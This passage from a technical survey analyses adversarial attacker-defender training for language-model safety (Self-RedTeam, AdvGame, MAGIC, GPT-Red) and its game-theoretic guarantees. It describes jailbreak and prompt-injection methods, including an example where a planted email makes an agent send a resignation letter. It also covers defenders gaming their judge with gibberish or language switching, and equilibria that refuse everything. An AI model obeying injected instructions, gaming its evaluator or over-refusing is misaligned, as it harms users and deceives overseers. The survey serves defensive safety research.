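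AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues at Meta, also trains two models but updates both after every batch. Its main novelty is a judge that only makes comparisons, because choosing the better of two replies is easier for a language model than scoring one on an absolute scale. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares the two prompts by their winning replies, so an attack does well only if even the better reply to it went wrong. A separate check ensures that an unfaithful rewrite of the seed never wins against a faithful one.

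The update then uses the winning reply y₁ and the losing reply y₂ to the same prompt. The defender minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] ),

where π is the probability that the current model gives a reply, π₀ the probability under the starting model, β a constant (0.1 in the experiments) and σ the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the winner, compared with where it started, by more than that of the loser. The attacker has the same loss, with prompts in place of replies.

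A fourth design lies between one model and two. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) keeps Self-RedTeam's rewards and judge but freezes the underlying model and trains two small sets of additional parameters, called LoRA adapters, one for each role. Each adapter adds about 2% to the parameter count of the 14-billion-parameter model. The paper's reason for separating the roles is that in a shared model every improvement to the defender also changes the model that writes the attacks, which weakens the pressure on the defender.

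### Should the attacker gain exactly what the defender loses?

In Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and the anchored method, the attacker's main reward is the negative of the defender's, as in the control game. MAGIC's attacker also earns a bonus for writing in the right format, but this bonus depends only on the attacker's own output, so subtracting it from the defender's reward would make the rewards exactly opposed without changing any of the defender's choices. In the control game, the penalty γ²|w|² on the adversary likewise depends only on the adversary's own move. The penalties for drifting from the starting model are harder to treat this way, because the defender's penalty depends on which prompts the attacker sends.

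Paulus and colleagues reject opposed rewards for AdvGame because the attacker could then win by provoking gibberish. The defender is meant to deflect harmful requests by offering safe information on a related subject, and gibberish is neither a deflection nor an answer. The researchers argue that this would make the attacker's task too easy, and that training would not approach the equilibrium or produce a robust defender. AdvGame instead swaps the criteria, rewarding the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or deflects harmless ones. The attacker then gains nothing by provoking gibberish, although the defender still does badly.

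The control game's bound covers every disturbance, however crude, so by that standard an attacker that provokes gibberish has found a real fault. A defender at the equilibrium of the game with opposed payoffs would not have this fault, since a sensible reply is always available and scores higher. The objection to opposed payoffs is therefore about how well the models learn. The attacker may settle on an easy trick early and never discover a real jailbreak. When a low penalty on the disturbance lets the adversary's gains grow without limit, control theorists raise the penalty and keep the payoffs opposed.

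The reward for gibberish also depends on the judge. Suppose WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and as no refusal, and both of Self-RedTeam's reward amounts are 1. After a harmful prompt, gibberish gives the attacker 0, compared with −2 for a refusal and 2 for a harmful answer. After a harmless prompt, gibberish gives the defender the full reward. Under these labels, the greater danger is that the defender learns to produce gibberish itself. The defender in *Learning to Attack and Defend* could similarly evade the judge by switching languages. The Microsoft team countered this by cancelling the reward when more than 30% of the letters in a reply to an English request were outside the Latin alphabet.

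AdvGame's swap removes part of what the control game covers. On harmful seeds, its attacker still searches for the prompts most likely to make the defender comply, which is the harm developers worry about most. But no player searches for prompts that make the defender produce nonsense, because finding one earns no reward.

The published experiments do not settle whether opposed rewards train worse defenders. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that uses numerical scores and GRPO, as MAGIC does, but keeps the swapped criteria. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.3% of the time against its Qwen 7B defender and 41.1% against Self-RedTeam's, but the two systems also differ in their judges and in whether the roles share parameters. MAGIC, which used opposed rewards, reached an attack success rate of 19.8% in its own tests, and its 7B model's conversation scores barely changed. Some of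 La Malfa and colleagues' runs, which also used opposed rewards, collapsed into nonsense, such as a row of exclamation marks. They attribute this to instability in training the adapters.

### Results on fixed prompts

The simplest tests use a fixed list of attacks that researchers wrote or collected. All four groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. The first three number columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last column gives the percentage of harmless lookalike prompts that the model answered, before and after training with the group's own system.

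| Source | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | Group's own system | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4 | 48.9 | Self-RedTeam | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 (AdvGame) | 100 → 94.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 (MAGIC) | 99.2 → 96.8 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 (anchored) | 99.2 → 98.8 |

The same untrained model scores from 69.6% to 89.7%, partly because the groups use different judges. Paulus and colleagues, for example, use GPT-4o, and Wen and colleagues use Qwen3Guard. Only comparisons within a row are reliable. The last three rows each include Self-RedTeam as a baseline. AdvGame and MAGIC beat it by a wide margin, while the anchored method does slightly worse.

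The same problem affects comparisons with *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The Microsoft team's own defender scored 31.7% with a small attacker and 21.2% with a larger one. The team compared these scores with AdvGame's 8.5%, which it copied from Paulus and colleagues. The untrained model scored 85.9% in the Microsoft tests, while AdvGame started from a much lower baseline.

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu and colleagues report a fall from 74.2% to 37.2%. The model still answered 96.9% of the harmless lookalikes, down from 99.2%. Wen and colleagues measured the untrained model at 58.3%, Self-RedTeam at 40.2% and MAGIC at 7.6%. But at this size, MAGIC also reduced the model's compliance with the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark of requests that only sound dangerous, from 93.6% to 88.8%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, and its accuracy on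 the graduate-level science questions of GPQA fell from 38.1% to 33.7%.

AdvGame's worst side effect was on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Compliance on XSTest, another over-refusal benchmark, rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so using only one of these benchmarks could have hidden or exaggerated the problem. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed for either model trained with AdvGame.

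The anchored method helps most on the smallest model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 94.9% of the time before training, 88.5% after Self-RedTeam and 72.1% after the anchored method. The anchored model also kept almost all its accuracy on reasoning and mathematics tests (73.8%, against 74.5% before training), while Self-RedTeam's fell to 67.1%. At 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded 66.1% of the time against 70.6% for the anchored method. The over-refusal figures for the anchored method are less reliable, because La Malfa and colleagues give the 7-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmless XSTest questions as 88.4% in one table and 91.5% in another.

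### Does training the attacker matter?

These results compare whole systems, which differ in many ways. Three groups also tested the effect of the attacker's learning by removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

Liu and colleagues trained some defenders on a fixed set of prompts and others against an attacker that was also learning. When both 14B models had the extra conversational training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against the one trained on fixed prompts and 37.2% of the time against the one trained with a learning attacker. Training the attacker too made the reinforcement-learning phase take 44–48% longer.

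When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to write in the right format, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time on WildJailbreak, against 8.5% for full AdvGame, and 5.1% against 4.7% on HarmBench, another standard set of attacks. Other changes to AdvGame raised the WildJailbreak rate more. It was 30.8% when the judge scored each reply separately instead of comparing pairs, and 49.5% when the latest version of each model generated the training examples instead of a running average of recent versions. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore comes from details of the learning method that have no counterpart in game theory.

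Wen and colleagues found the opposite effect on attack success. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen, already skilled attacker, compared with 19.8% against the defender from the full MAGIC system. But the defender trained with the frozen attacker was more evasive. It complied with 81.2% of XSTest's harmless questions instead of 94.5%, and won 23.5% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons instead of 33.2%. The main benefit of letting the attacker learn in MAGIC was therefore less over-refusal.

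Random variation makes small differences hard to interpret. The Microsoft team ran each training variant three times. Average success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% (standard deviation 5.4 points) for the full method and 32.1% (standard deviation 16.9 points) without the attacker's head start.

### Results against attacks that adapt

Adaptive attacks adjust to the defender, unlike a fixed list of prompts, so they come closer to the worst case that an H-infinity bound covers. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt after each failed attempt. TAP does the same but explores several branches of revisions. GCG uses the defender's gradients to find strings of characters, often unreadable, that make a harmful answer more likely. AutoDAN searches automatically for effective prompts, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table gives attack success rates in percent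 against Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training, as each system's developers measured them.

| Attack | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5 → 18.5 | 45.0 → 7.2 | 44.4 → 25.3 |
| TAP | – | 48.8 → 10.0 | 63.8 → 35.6 |
| GCG | – | 61.6 → 25.3 | 43.9 → 11.3 |
| AutoDAN | 55.5 → 33.6 | – | 47.8 → 24.4 |
| X-Teaming | 88.0 → 80.0 | – | 94.9 → 85.4 |

Training helped against every attack in the table, including kinds not used in training. But the protection varied with how closely the attack resembled the training opponent. AdvGame's attacker writes readable prompts, and AdvGame did best against PAIR and TAP, which do the same. One in four GCG attacks still succeeded against AdvGame, slightly more than the 23.4% that succeeded against Self-RedTeam in the same tests. Paulus and colleagues say they target natural-language attacks and leave unreadable ones to other defences,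 such as filters that look for improbable text.

Attacks over several turns were the hardest to stop. X-Teaming, one such attack, succeeded 76% of the time against the untrained 14B model and 66% of the time against Self-RedTeam's version, although Self-RedTeam had halved the success rate of WildJailbreak's fixed prompts on the same model. Against MAGIC's 7B model, X-Teaming succeeded on 85.4% of harmful requests, where a request counts as a success if any of ten strategies works. Counted by individual prompts, the rate fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. Wen and colleagues changed the attacker's instructions to let it respond to earlier replies, but gave it no separate training examples for conversations.

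A model can also overfit to the judge used in its training. To check for this, Liu and colleagues trained a second defender with Qwen3Guard as its judge and tested it with WildGuard. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the original defender. Liu and colleagues also used separate judges for the adaptive attacks. The defender's gains persisted in both tests, so they probably do not come from flaws specific to WildGuard.

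The adaptive results cover only five search methods, each with a limited number of attempts. Results against the same AdvGame defender were 7.2% for PAIR and 25.3% for GCG, so the estimate of the worst case depends heavily on the search method.

### Learned attackers at frontier developers

Developers of the most capable models have applied this training mostly to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang and others, October 2025) is one academic paper on this problem. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses population-based training, in which a player practises against a pool of opponents instead of only the latest one.

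OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker can test a draft attack in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting a final version. In one demonstration, it planted an email that told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company gave no success rates. It called deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging" and said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

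OpenAI gave a much fuller account in July 2026 in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. A round begins with an ordinary agent task, such as finding a document or fixing code. The training system chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as one search result, and a goal for the attack, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. If the submission breaks the rules, for instance by editing something a real outsider could not reach, it earns zero. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the result.

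GPT-Red combines both kinds of payoff. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it. For injections hidden in an agent's material, the rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal, and the defender for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task. An attack that merely confuses the defender therefore earns neither player a reward. AdvGame applies the same rule to gibberish.

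The attacker trained against many defenders at once, because in early tests with a single defender it settled into a narrow range of attacks. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders that trained against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside them. The defenders that trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

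OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, on a mix of ordinary tasks and attacks that GPT-Red had produced. Wallace and colleagues used the weaker half of these attacks for training and kept the stronger half for testing. On the held-out attacks, task types and datasets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not been trained against a learned attacker of this strength. The Hacker News (2026) reported OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.6 had six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, in which the user writes the attack.

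Two further tests used scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. In the first, GPT-5.6 withstood all the attacks that human competitors had written, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. These attacks were prerecorded, so they could not adapt to the model. In the second, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and could adapt them through repeated access to GPT-5.6, but fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's work, however, so this result is weaker evidence of how it would do against an attacker with a different style. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red had so far trained less on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and attacks hidden in images. OpenAI separately reported, in GPT-5.6's safety documentation, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which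 are single prompts that work for many harmful requests.

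## What an equilibrium of the prompt game would guarantee

Each result so far comes from a particular list of prompts or a particular way of searching for them, so none covers an attack that nobody has tried. Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about every possible prompt, which describes the defender that Self-RedTeam would produce if training reached a Nash equilibrium. This theorem and a variant in the MAGIC paper are the nearest counterparts to the H-infinity bound in this literature.

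### Theorem 1 in two steps

Theorem 1 uses a simpler payoff than the training runs. A judge gives every pair of prompt and reply a score between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt. The defender tries to maximize the average score V(A, D) and the attacker tries to minimize it, where A is the attacker's strategy and D is the defender's. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium (A\*, D\*), the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe.

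The proof uses the fact that neither player gains by deviating alone.

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score 0. Since this cannot be an improvement, V(A\*, D\*) ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending a single prompt x every time. Since this cannot lower the score, D\* must score at least V(A\*, D\*) on x.

Putting the steps together gives

score of D\* on x ≥ V(A\*, D\*) ≥ 0 for every prompt x.

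Liu and colleagues make the same argument by contradiction. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the score to −1, and the defender would then do better by refusing. The argument also covers prompts that never came up in training or that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because the attacker would start sending any prompt that lowered the score.

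### The control proof's inequality, without a price

The second step is the left half of the saddle-point inequality, with the signs reversed because the defender maximises. The H-infinity proof uses the same half, but its payoff contains −γ²|w|², so its limit on cost rises with the energy of the disturbance. Theorem 1's payoff has no term that measures the attack, so its limit on harm is zero whether the attack is a one-line request or thousands of words of optimised gibberish.

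The limit is zero, rather than proportional to energy, because the defender can refuse. In the scalar control system, even a controller that measured each push before moving was penalized for the correction. Under Theorem 1's payoff, refusing brings the harm of any prompt to zero without penalty. A program that prints "I can't help with that" in reply to everything therefore satisfies the theorem's conclusion without any training. The theorem is interesting only if the equilibrium defender does something more useful, which the theorem does not guarantee.

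### Where the proof is loose

Self-RedTeam's training also rewards both players for following a format and the attacker for faithful rewriting, and these rewards are not part of the zero-sum payoff. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on the players' strategies. Attackers must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and defenders must not refuse harmless ones. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem then applies "verbatim", but it does not, because each step of the proof uses a forbidden strategy. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, including harmless prompts, and an attacker that sends one harmful prompt forever and so cannot produce harmless ones.

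The second step is easy to repair. The attacker can follow A\* 99% of the time and send x the remaining 1%. This attacker can still produce harmless prompts, and the overall score falls exactly when x scores below V(A\*, D\*), so the conclusion is the same. The first step needs an extra assumption, namely that some permitted defender scores at least 0 against any attacker. The natural candidate refuses harmful prompts and gives harmless answers to the rest. It exists if every harmless prompt has a safe answer and if a prompt's text determines whether it is harmful.

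The repaired theorem covers only the attackers that the rules allow. In training, penalties of limited size replace the rules, and Liu and colleagues argue that large enough penalties bring the players close to the equilibrium of the constrained game. Their evidence that the penalties were large enough is that the share of harmless replies in training settled near 100%. But a defender they trained on a fixed set of attacks also became almost perfectly harmless in training, which they attribute to overfitting. Attackers from outside the training run succeed more often. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues tested attackers trained with their own method against Self-RedTeam defenders on 100 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter defender and 18% against the 7-billion one. No attack would have succeeded against a defender at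 the equilibrium of a game that included these attackers and had an accurate judge.

Theorem 1 also treats the defender's reply to a prompt as a single text, whereas a language model draws its reply at random. The proof shows only that the average score over those replies is at least 0. For example, a question about medicine doses might have a careful answer that scores 1 and a reckless one that scores −1. A defender that gives each half the time averages 0 and meets the condition. This problem remains only for prompts that have a useful safe answer and that the equilibrium attacker has no reason to send. If no reply to a prompt beats a refusal, even one unsafe reply in a thousand would bring the average below 0. If the equilibrium attacker does send the prompt, the defender could gain by dropping the worse reply.

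Finally, "safe" in the theorem means that the judge rates the reply as safe. The attacker's reward depends on the judge's score, so it gains nothing from a harmful reply that the judge misses, even though a real attacker would want that reply. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a helpful one, that answer even scores above a refusal, and an equilibrium defender gives it. Paulus and colleagues found a milder version of this gap when their judge scored replies one at a time instead of in pairs. The reward curves looked better with single scores, but the two runs used different judges to compute them, and the defender trained with single scores was easier to attack.

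A judge that looks at one reply at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several replies. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies "mosaic attacks", in which the attacker splits a harmful goal into individually harmless questions. Every answer passes the judge, and the attacker then combines them. Theorem 1 applies to each answer separately, so it does not rule out such attacks.

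### The subgame-perfect version

Wen and colleagues set out to remove the averaging problem. At their subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt. They assume that every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback that scores at least 0. Their theorem then states that every reply the defender gives with positive probability scores at least 0, so the defender cannot offset bad replies with good ones.

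In the proof, let M be the highest score that any reply to a given prompt can earn. A defender averages M on that prompt if it always gives a top-scoring reply, and less if it sometimes gives a worse one. A defender playing a best response therefore gives only replies that score M, which is at least the fallback's score.

The proof does not involve the attacker, and it holds whether or not the payoffs are opposed. The theorem amounts to the statement that a defender which does as well as possible on every prompt never does worse than refusing, and an equilibrium defender does so by definition. This statement describes the goal more clearly than Theorem 1 does, but it does not depend on the game.

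The theorem also requires the sign of the score to show whether a reply is harmful. Wen and colleagues weight harmfulness at 1 and correct refusal at 0.5, so harmful replies score −1.5 or −0.5 and harmless ones score 0.5 or 1.5. With equal weights, a harmful reply to a harmless prompt would score 0 and count as safe.

No ordinary language model can be exactly at this equilibrium. A model builds its reply word by word from probabilities that are never quite zero, so every harmful reply has some chance of appearing unless the developer cuts off unlikely words when sampling. For a defender that is only close to the best, the guarantee is again about averages. If its average score on a harmful prompt is 0.03 below the maximum of 1.5, then harmful replies, which score 3 points less than refusals, can make up at most 1% of its replies to that prompt.

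In AdvGame, small probabilities of harm are part of the equilibrium itself, because the defender also pays for departing from its starting model. Paulus and colleagues give the solution in closed form:

π\*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R is the reply's reward and, as in AdvGame's loss, π₀ refers to the starting model and β is 0.1. A reply whose reward is 1 lower than another's keeps e⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 22,000, of its original odds. If the starting model gave the harmful reply nine times as often as the safe one, the equilibrium defender would still give it about once in 2,400 attempts. A reward difference of 1 means that the judge prefers the better reply 73% of the time, so flagrant violations, on which the judge is surer, would be much rarer. Wen and colleagues set the corresponding penalty to zero.

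### Why the saddle point comes cheaply

The control game has a saddle point only if the penalty on the disturbance is high enough, whereas the prompt game needs almost no conditions to have one, because the defender sees the whole prompt before answering.

Let m(x) be the best score that any reply to prompt x can earn. If the attacker commits first, the defender gives the best reply to whatever prompt arrives, so the attacker should send a prompt with the lowest m(x). If the defender commits first, it commits to a rule that covers every possible prompt. With unlimited capacity, that rule can contain the best reply to each prompt, so the attacker should again send a prompt with the lowest m(x). The payoff in both cases is the smallest value of m(x). This result requires no curvature and no penalty on the attack.

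The attacker has little influence on such an equilibrium. Under Self-RedTeam's training rewards, with both reward amounts set to 1, the defender can earn the top score of 2 on every prompt by refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. All attacks do equally badly against an ideal defender, so any attacker strategy forms an equilibrium with it. The equilibrium therefore doesn't indicate which attacks to train on. The attacker is useful only while the defender still makes mistakes, because it can find the prompts that cause them.

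A real defender cannot choose each reply independently, because all its replies come from the same few billion weights. Developers fix those weights before the attack arrives, and changing them to improve one reply can make another worse. Suppose a small model cannot tell a harmful prompt from a harmless lookalike, so it has to treat them the same way. Under Self-RedTeam's rewards, its options are as follows.

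| Reply to both prompts | Score if the prompt is harmful | Score if the prompt is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2 | 0 |
| Answer in full | −2 | 2 |

If the attacker picks a prompt first, the developer can choose weights to suit it and score 2. If the developer fixes the weights first, the attacker picks whichever prompt is worse for the developer, and the best score a single fixed reply can guarantee is 0. The order of moves therefore matters, as it did for the filter that could screen for role-play or for translation but not for both.

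Randomising restores the saddle point, but the best defender still answers the harmful prompt in full one time in three. This defender refuses two thirds of the time and so averages 2/3 on either prompt, while the attacker sends the harmful prompt one third of the time. Neither player gains by deviating, and the average score on every prompt is positive, as Theorem 1 concludes. A bland, harmless reply to both prompts would avoid the harm, since the judge would score it 0 on the harmful prompt and 2 on the harmless one, but it would not help anyone.

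With larger networks, randomising over replies may not be enough. A saddle point may require choosing at random between two whole networks, and there may be no single network that behaves like the mixture. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) observe that a payoff can be badly behaved as a function of the weights but well behaved as a function of what the networks do. The prompt game has such a payoff, because the average score is linear in the attacker's probabilities and in the defender's. For such games, Gidel and colleagues prove that neural networks can reach an approximate equilibrium. They find an equilibrium among mixtures of networks, show that a mixture of a few networks comes close to it, and then build one larger network that approximates that mixture.

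That result makes an equilibrium between trained models more plausible but narrows the guarantee, because players at a limited-capacity equilibrium are safe only from opponents with the same limits. Search programs such as GCG and people who invent jailbreaks do not have those limits.

Self-RedTeam complicates this further by using one set of weights for both roles. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, but here an update to one player also changes the other. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues explain that when the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack prompt less likely, so the model learns to stop sending prompts it already handles. When an attack succeeds, the update pushes the same weights both to repeat the attack and to remove the weakness behind it. They conclude that a proper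 saddle-point problem needs separate policies. Liu and colleagues measured one symptom of sharing weights. When they sampled Llama 3.1 8B's attacker outputs from training, 25% were refusals to write an attack, compared with at most 0.11% for the Qwen models. They attribute this to Llama's tendency to refuse, which carries over into the attacker's role.

The theorem's conclusion also conflicts with the attacker's role. A model that is safe on every prompt would have to refuse the attacker's instructions if a user typed them, yet training requires the same weights to follow those instructions. Both can hold only if the model can distinguish the roles by a signal that users cannot imitate. This sharpens Paulus and colleagues' objection to shared weights.

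### One text, two possible senders

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium. They observe that the defender's problem does not depend on the attacker and splits into a separate problem for each prompt. Solving these problems gives the defender's strategy, which then determines the attacker's best response.

The observation holds for a defender that knows which seed the prompt came from. In their derivation, the optimal reply depends on the seed, whether it is harmful, and the prompt. They add that the trained model sees only the prompt and has to infer the rest. That inference can depend on the attacker. For example, a request for a phone script that persuades an employee to reset a password could be a faithful rewrite of a harmful seed about breaking into a company, or of a harmless one about training staff to recognise such calls.

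Suppose that deflecting this request scores 1 if the seed was harmful and −1 if it was harmless, that complying scores the reverse, and that half of all seeds are harmful. If the attacker writes this text for 9 in every 1,000 harmful seeds and 1 in every 1,000 harmless ones, 90% of its appearances come from harmful seeds, so deflecting averages 0.8 and complying −0.8. If the attacker swaps the two rates, the averages also swap, and complying becomes the best reply. The defender's expected scores are therefore independent of the attacker's strategy only where the text settles whether the seed was harmful. Elsewhere, an equilibrium still exists under standard conditions, because each player's objective remains concave in its own strategy, but the argument that the equilibrium is unique no longer holds.

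Theorem 4.1 in *Reflections and Fragments* concerns a prompt that is useful to answer in one context and completes a harmful plan in another. By the theorem, a defender that sees only the current prompt cannot have both zero failures and any helpfulness on that prompt, because zero failures means refusing it every time. The controller with incomplete measurements faced a similar problem, but Bernhard could replace the missing information with a worst-case estimate and still obtain a useful bound.

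### The defender that always refuses

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues challenge the usefulness of Theorem 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, they construct two equilibria in which the attacker sends only harmful prompts, on which no safe reply can score more than 0. In the first, the defender refuses everything and scores 0. No other defender does better against these prompts, and no attacker can push a refusing defender below 0, so neither side gains by deviating. In the second, the defender is an "oracle" that handles harmful prompts safely and would answer harmless ones as helpfully as possible. The attacker avoids harmless prompts because they would raise the defender's score, so this is also an equilibrium.

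The defender's payoff is 0 in both equilibria, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, although the paper presents them as the low and high extremes of that payoff. The two defenders differ only on prompts that the attacker never sends. This strengthens the objection, because training on the score does not favor the useful defender.

The always-refuse equilibrium depends on an attacker that sends no harmless prompts that have useful answers. La Malfa and colleagues justify this by confining the attacker to strategies near a reference attacker that concentrates on harmful prompts. They prove that moving a fraction δ of the attacker's probability changes the score by at most 2δ. But half of the seeds for Self-RedTeam's attacker are harmless. If helpful answers to those prompts score 1, a defender that always refuses loses an average of 0.5 per round, and always refusing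 is no longer a best response.

In theory, the refusal rewards in Self-RedTeam's training rule out this equilibrium. Against a defender that always refuses, the attacker earns −2 from a harmful prompt and 0 from a harmless one, so it switches to harmless prompts, and the defender then gains by answering them. The same rewards also give a stronger guarantee than Theorem 1. The value of this game is 2, so the left half of the saddle-point inequality requires the defender to average at least 2 on every prompt. Since 2 is also the maximum, every reply must earn it. The equilibrium defender therefore refuses every harmful prompt and gives a harmless answer to every harmless one, even when its replies are sampled at random.

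This stronger guarantee still depends on the judge. If WildGuard mislabels a harmless question as harmful, the equilibrium defender must refuse it. WildGuard's labels also do not measure the quality of an answer. Finally, the guarantee assumes a defender with enough capacity to tell all the prompts apart, which the small model in the table lacks.

MAGIC's refusal reward allows an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything, because the reward depends on the seed instead of the rewritten prompt. With Wen and colleagues' weights, a defender that always refuses earns 1.5 when the seed is harmful and 0.5 when it is harmless. Half the seeds are of each kind, so it averages 1 whatever the attacker writes. If the attacker ignores its seed and always writes the same text, the text carries no information about the seed, and no defender can average more than 1 against it. Neither side can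 gain by deviating, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The problem does not arise in Wen and colleagues' theorem, where the score depends only on the prompt and the reply. In practice, MAGIC's 7-billion-parameter defender continued to answer most harmless prompts, but the reward alone does not ensure this.

Even a well-designed refusal reward does not guarantee that training ends near the useful equilibrium. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the usual rewards but without private reasoning before each move. WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but the share of harmless lookalikes that the model answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%. With private reasoning, the model answered 85.2% of them. With the extra conversational training as well, it answered 93.6%, but attacks succeeded 21.4% of the time. The refusal reward was the same throughout, so the differences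 came from other parts of the training setup.

Liu and Natasha Jaques, who co-supervised Self-RedTeam, also co-wrote *Reflections and Fragments*, which accepts the objection. It shows that if the payoff counts only harm, refusing everything is an optimal strategy, so reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a useful defender. It proposes requiring zero failures first, then choosing the defender that is most helpful in the worst case among those that meet this requirement. Adding a refusal penalty to a single score, by contrast, allows some harm in exchange for enough help, which is why the small model in the table answered a harmful prompt one time in three. With zero failures required, that model would refuse both prompts, and its helpfulness on the harmless one would be zero.

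### The theorem as a direction

In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) says that more than a billion people use language models every week, yet current safety techniques come with no guarantee. The usual practice is to attack a fixed model and train on the prompts that succeed, but these attacks tend to find the same few exploits. A game in which both sides learn has an equilibrium at which the defender is safe against any prompt. Jaques claims only that this theorem is "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model".

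The argument has some force. A defender can be perfect on a fixed set of prompts and fail on the next one, so reaching the optimum of ordinary safety training does not guarantee safety against new attacks. The game's equilibrium, at least, is safe by construction if the judge is right. An approximate equilibrium also gives some protection. If neither player could gain more than ε by deviating, then under Theorem 1's payoff V(A\*, D\*) is at least −ε, and the average score on any prompt is at least −2ε. On prompts where no reply beats a refusal, at most a fraction 2ε of the defender's replies are unsafe, which is one in fifty when ε = 0.01.

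Jaques also expects the attacker to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks" as the defender keeps patching its weaknesses. An equilibrium does not require this, since the attacker could repeat one worst-case prompt. The data also support only a weaker version of the claim. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each kind of training into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks. Self-RedTeam's attacker used no single tactic for more than 30%, and its spread was equivalent to 4.6 equally common tactics, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. This is a real improvement, but the attacks were still concentrated in a small part of the list.

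The talk's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95% in harmful outputs, also depends on which prompts one counts. The success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 6.3% to 0.3% on plain harmful requests, but from 67.5% to 21.4% on WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

If we treat the theorem's equilibrium as something to move toward, it is hard to know how close a given defender has come. The number ε includes the most that any attacker could gain, so measuring it requires finding the worst prompt against the defender. A control engineer can skip this search, because a single suitable P in the bounded real lemma proves the bound for every disturbance. For a language model, the only available way to estimate ε is to attack the model, and a weak attacker gives an estimate that is too low.

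## Conversations and agent runs as games with a changing state

The prompt game splits into a separate contest for each prompt, but a differential game does not, because both players move a shared state and react to it. The value of a differential game at a given state and time is the remaining payoff if both players play optimally from then on.

Isaacs computed this value backwards from the end of the game. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* traces the idea to his first RAND paper, of November 1951, which already contained rudimentary forms of dynamic programming and backward analysis. In modern notation, the Isaacs equation is

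−∂V/∂t = min over u, max over w of [L(x, u, w) + ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, w)],

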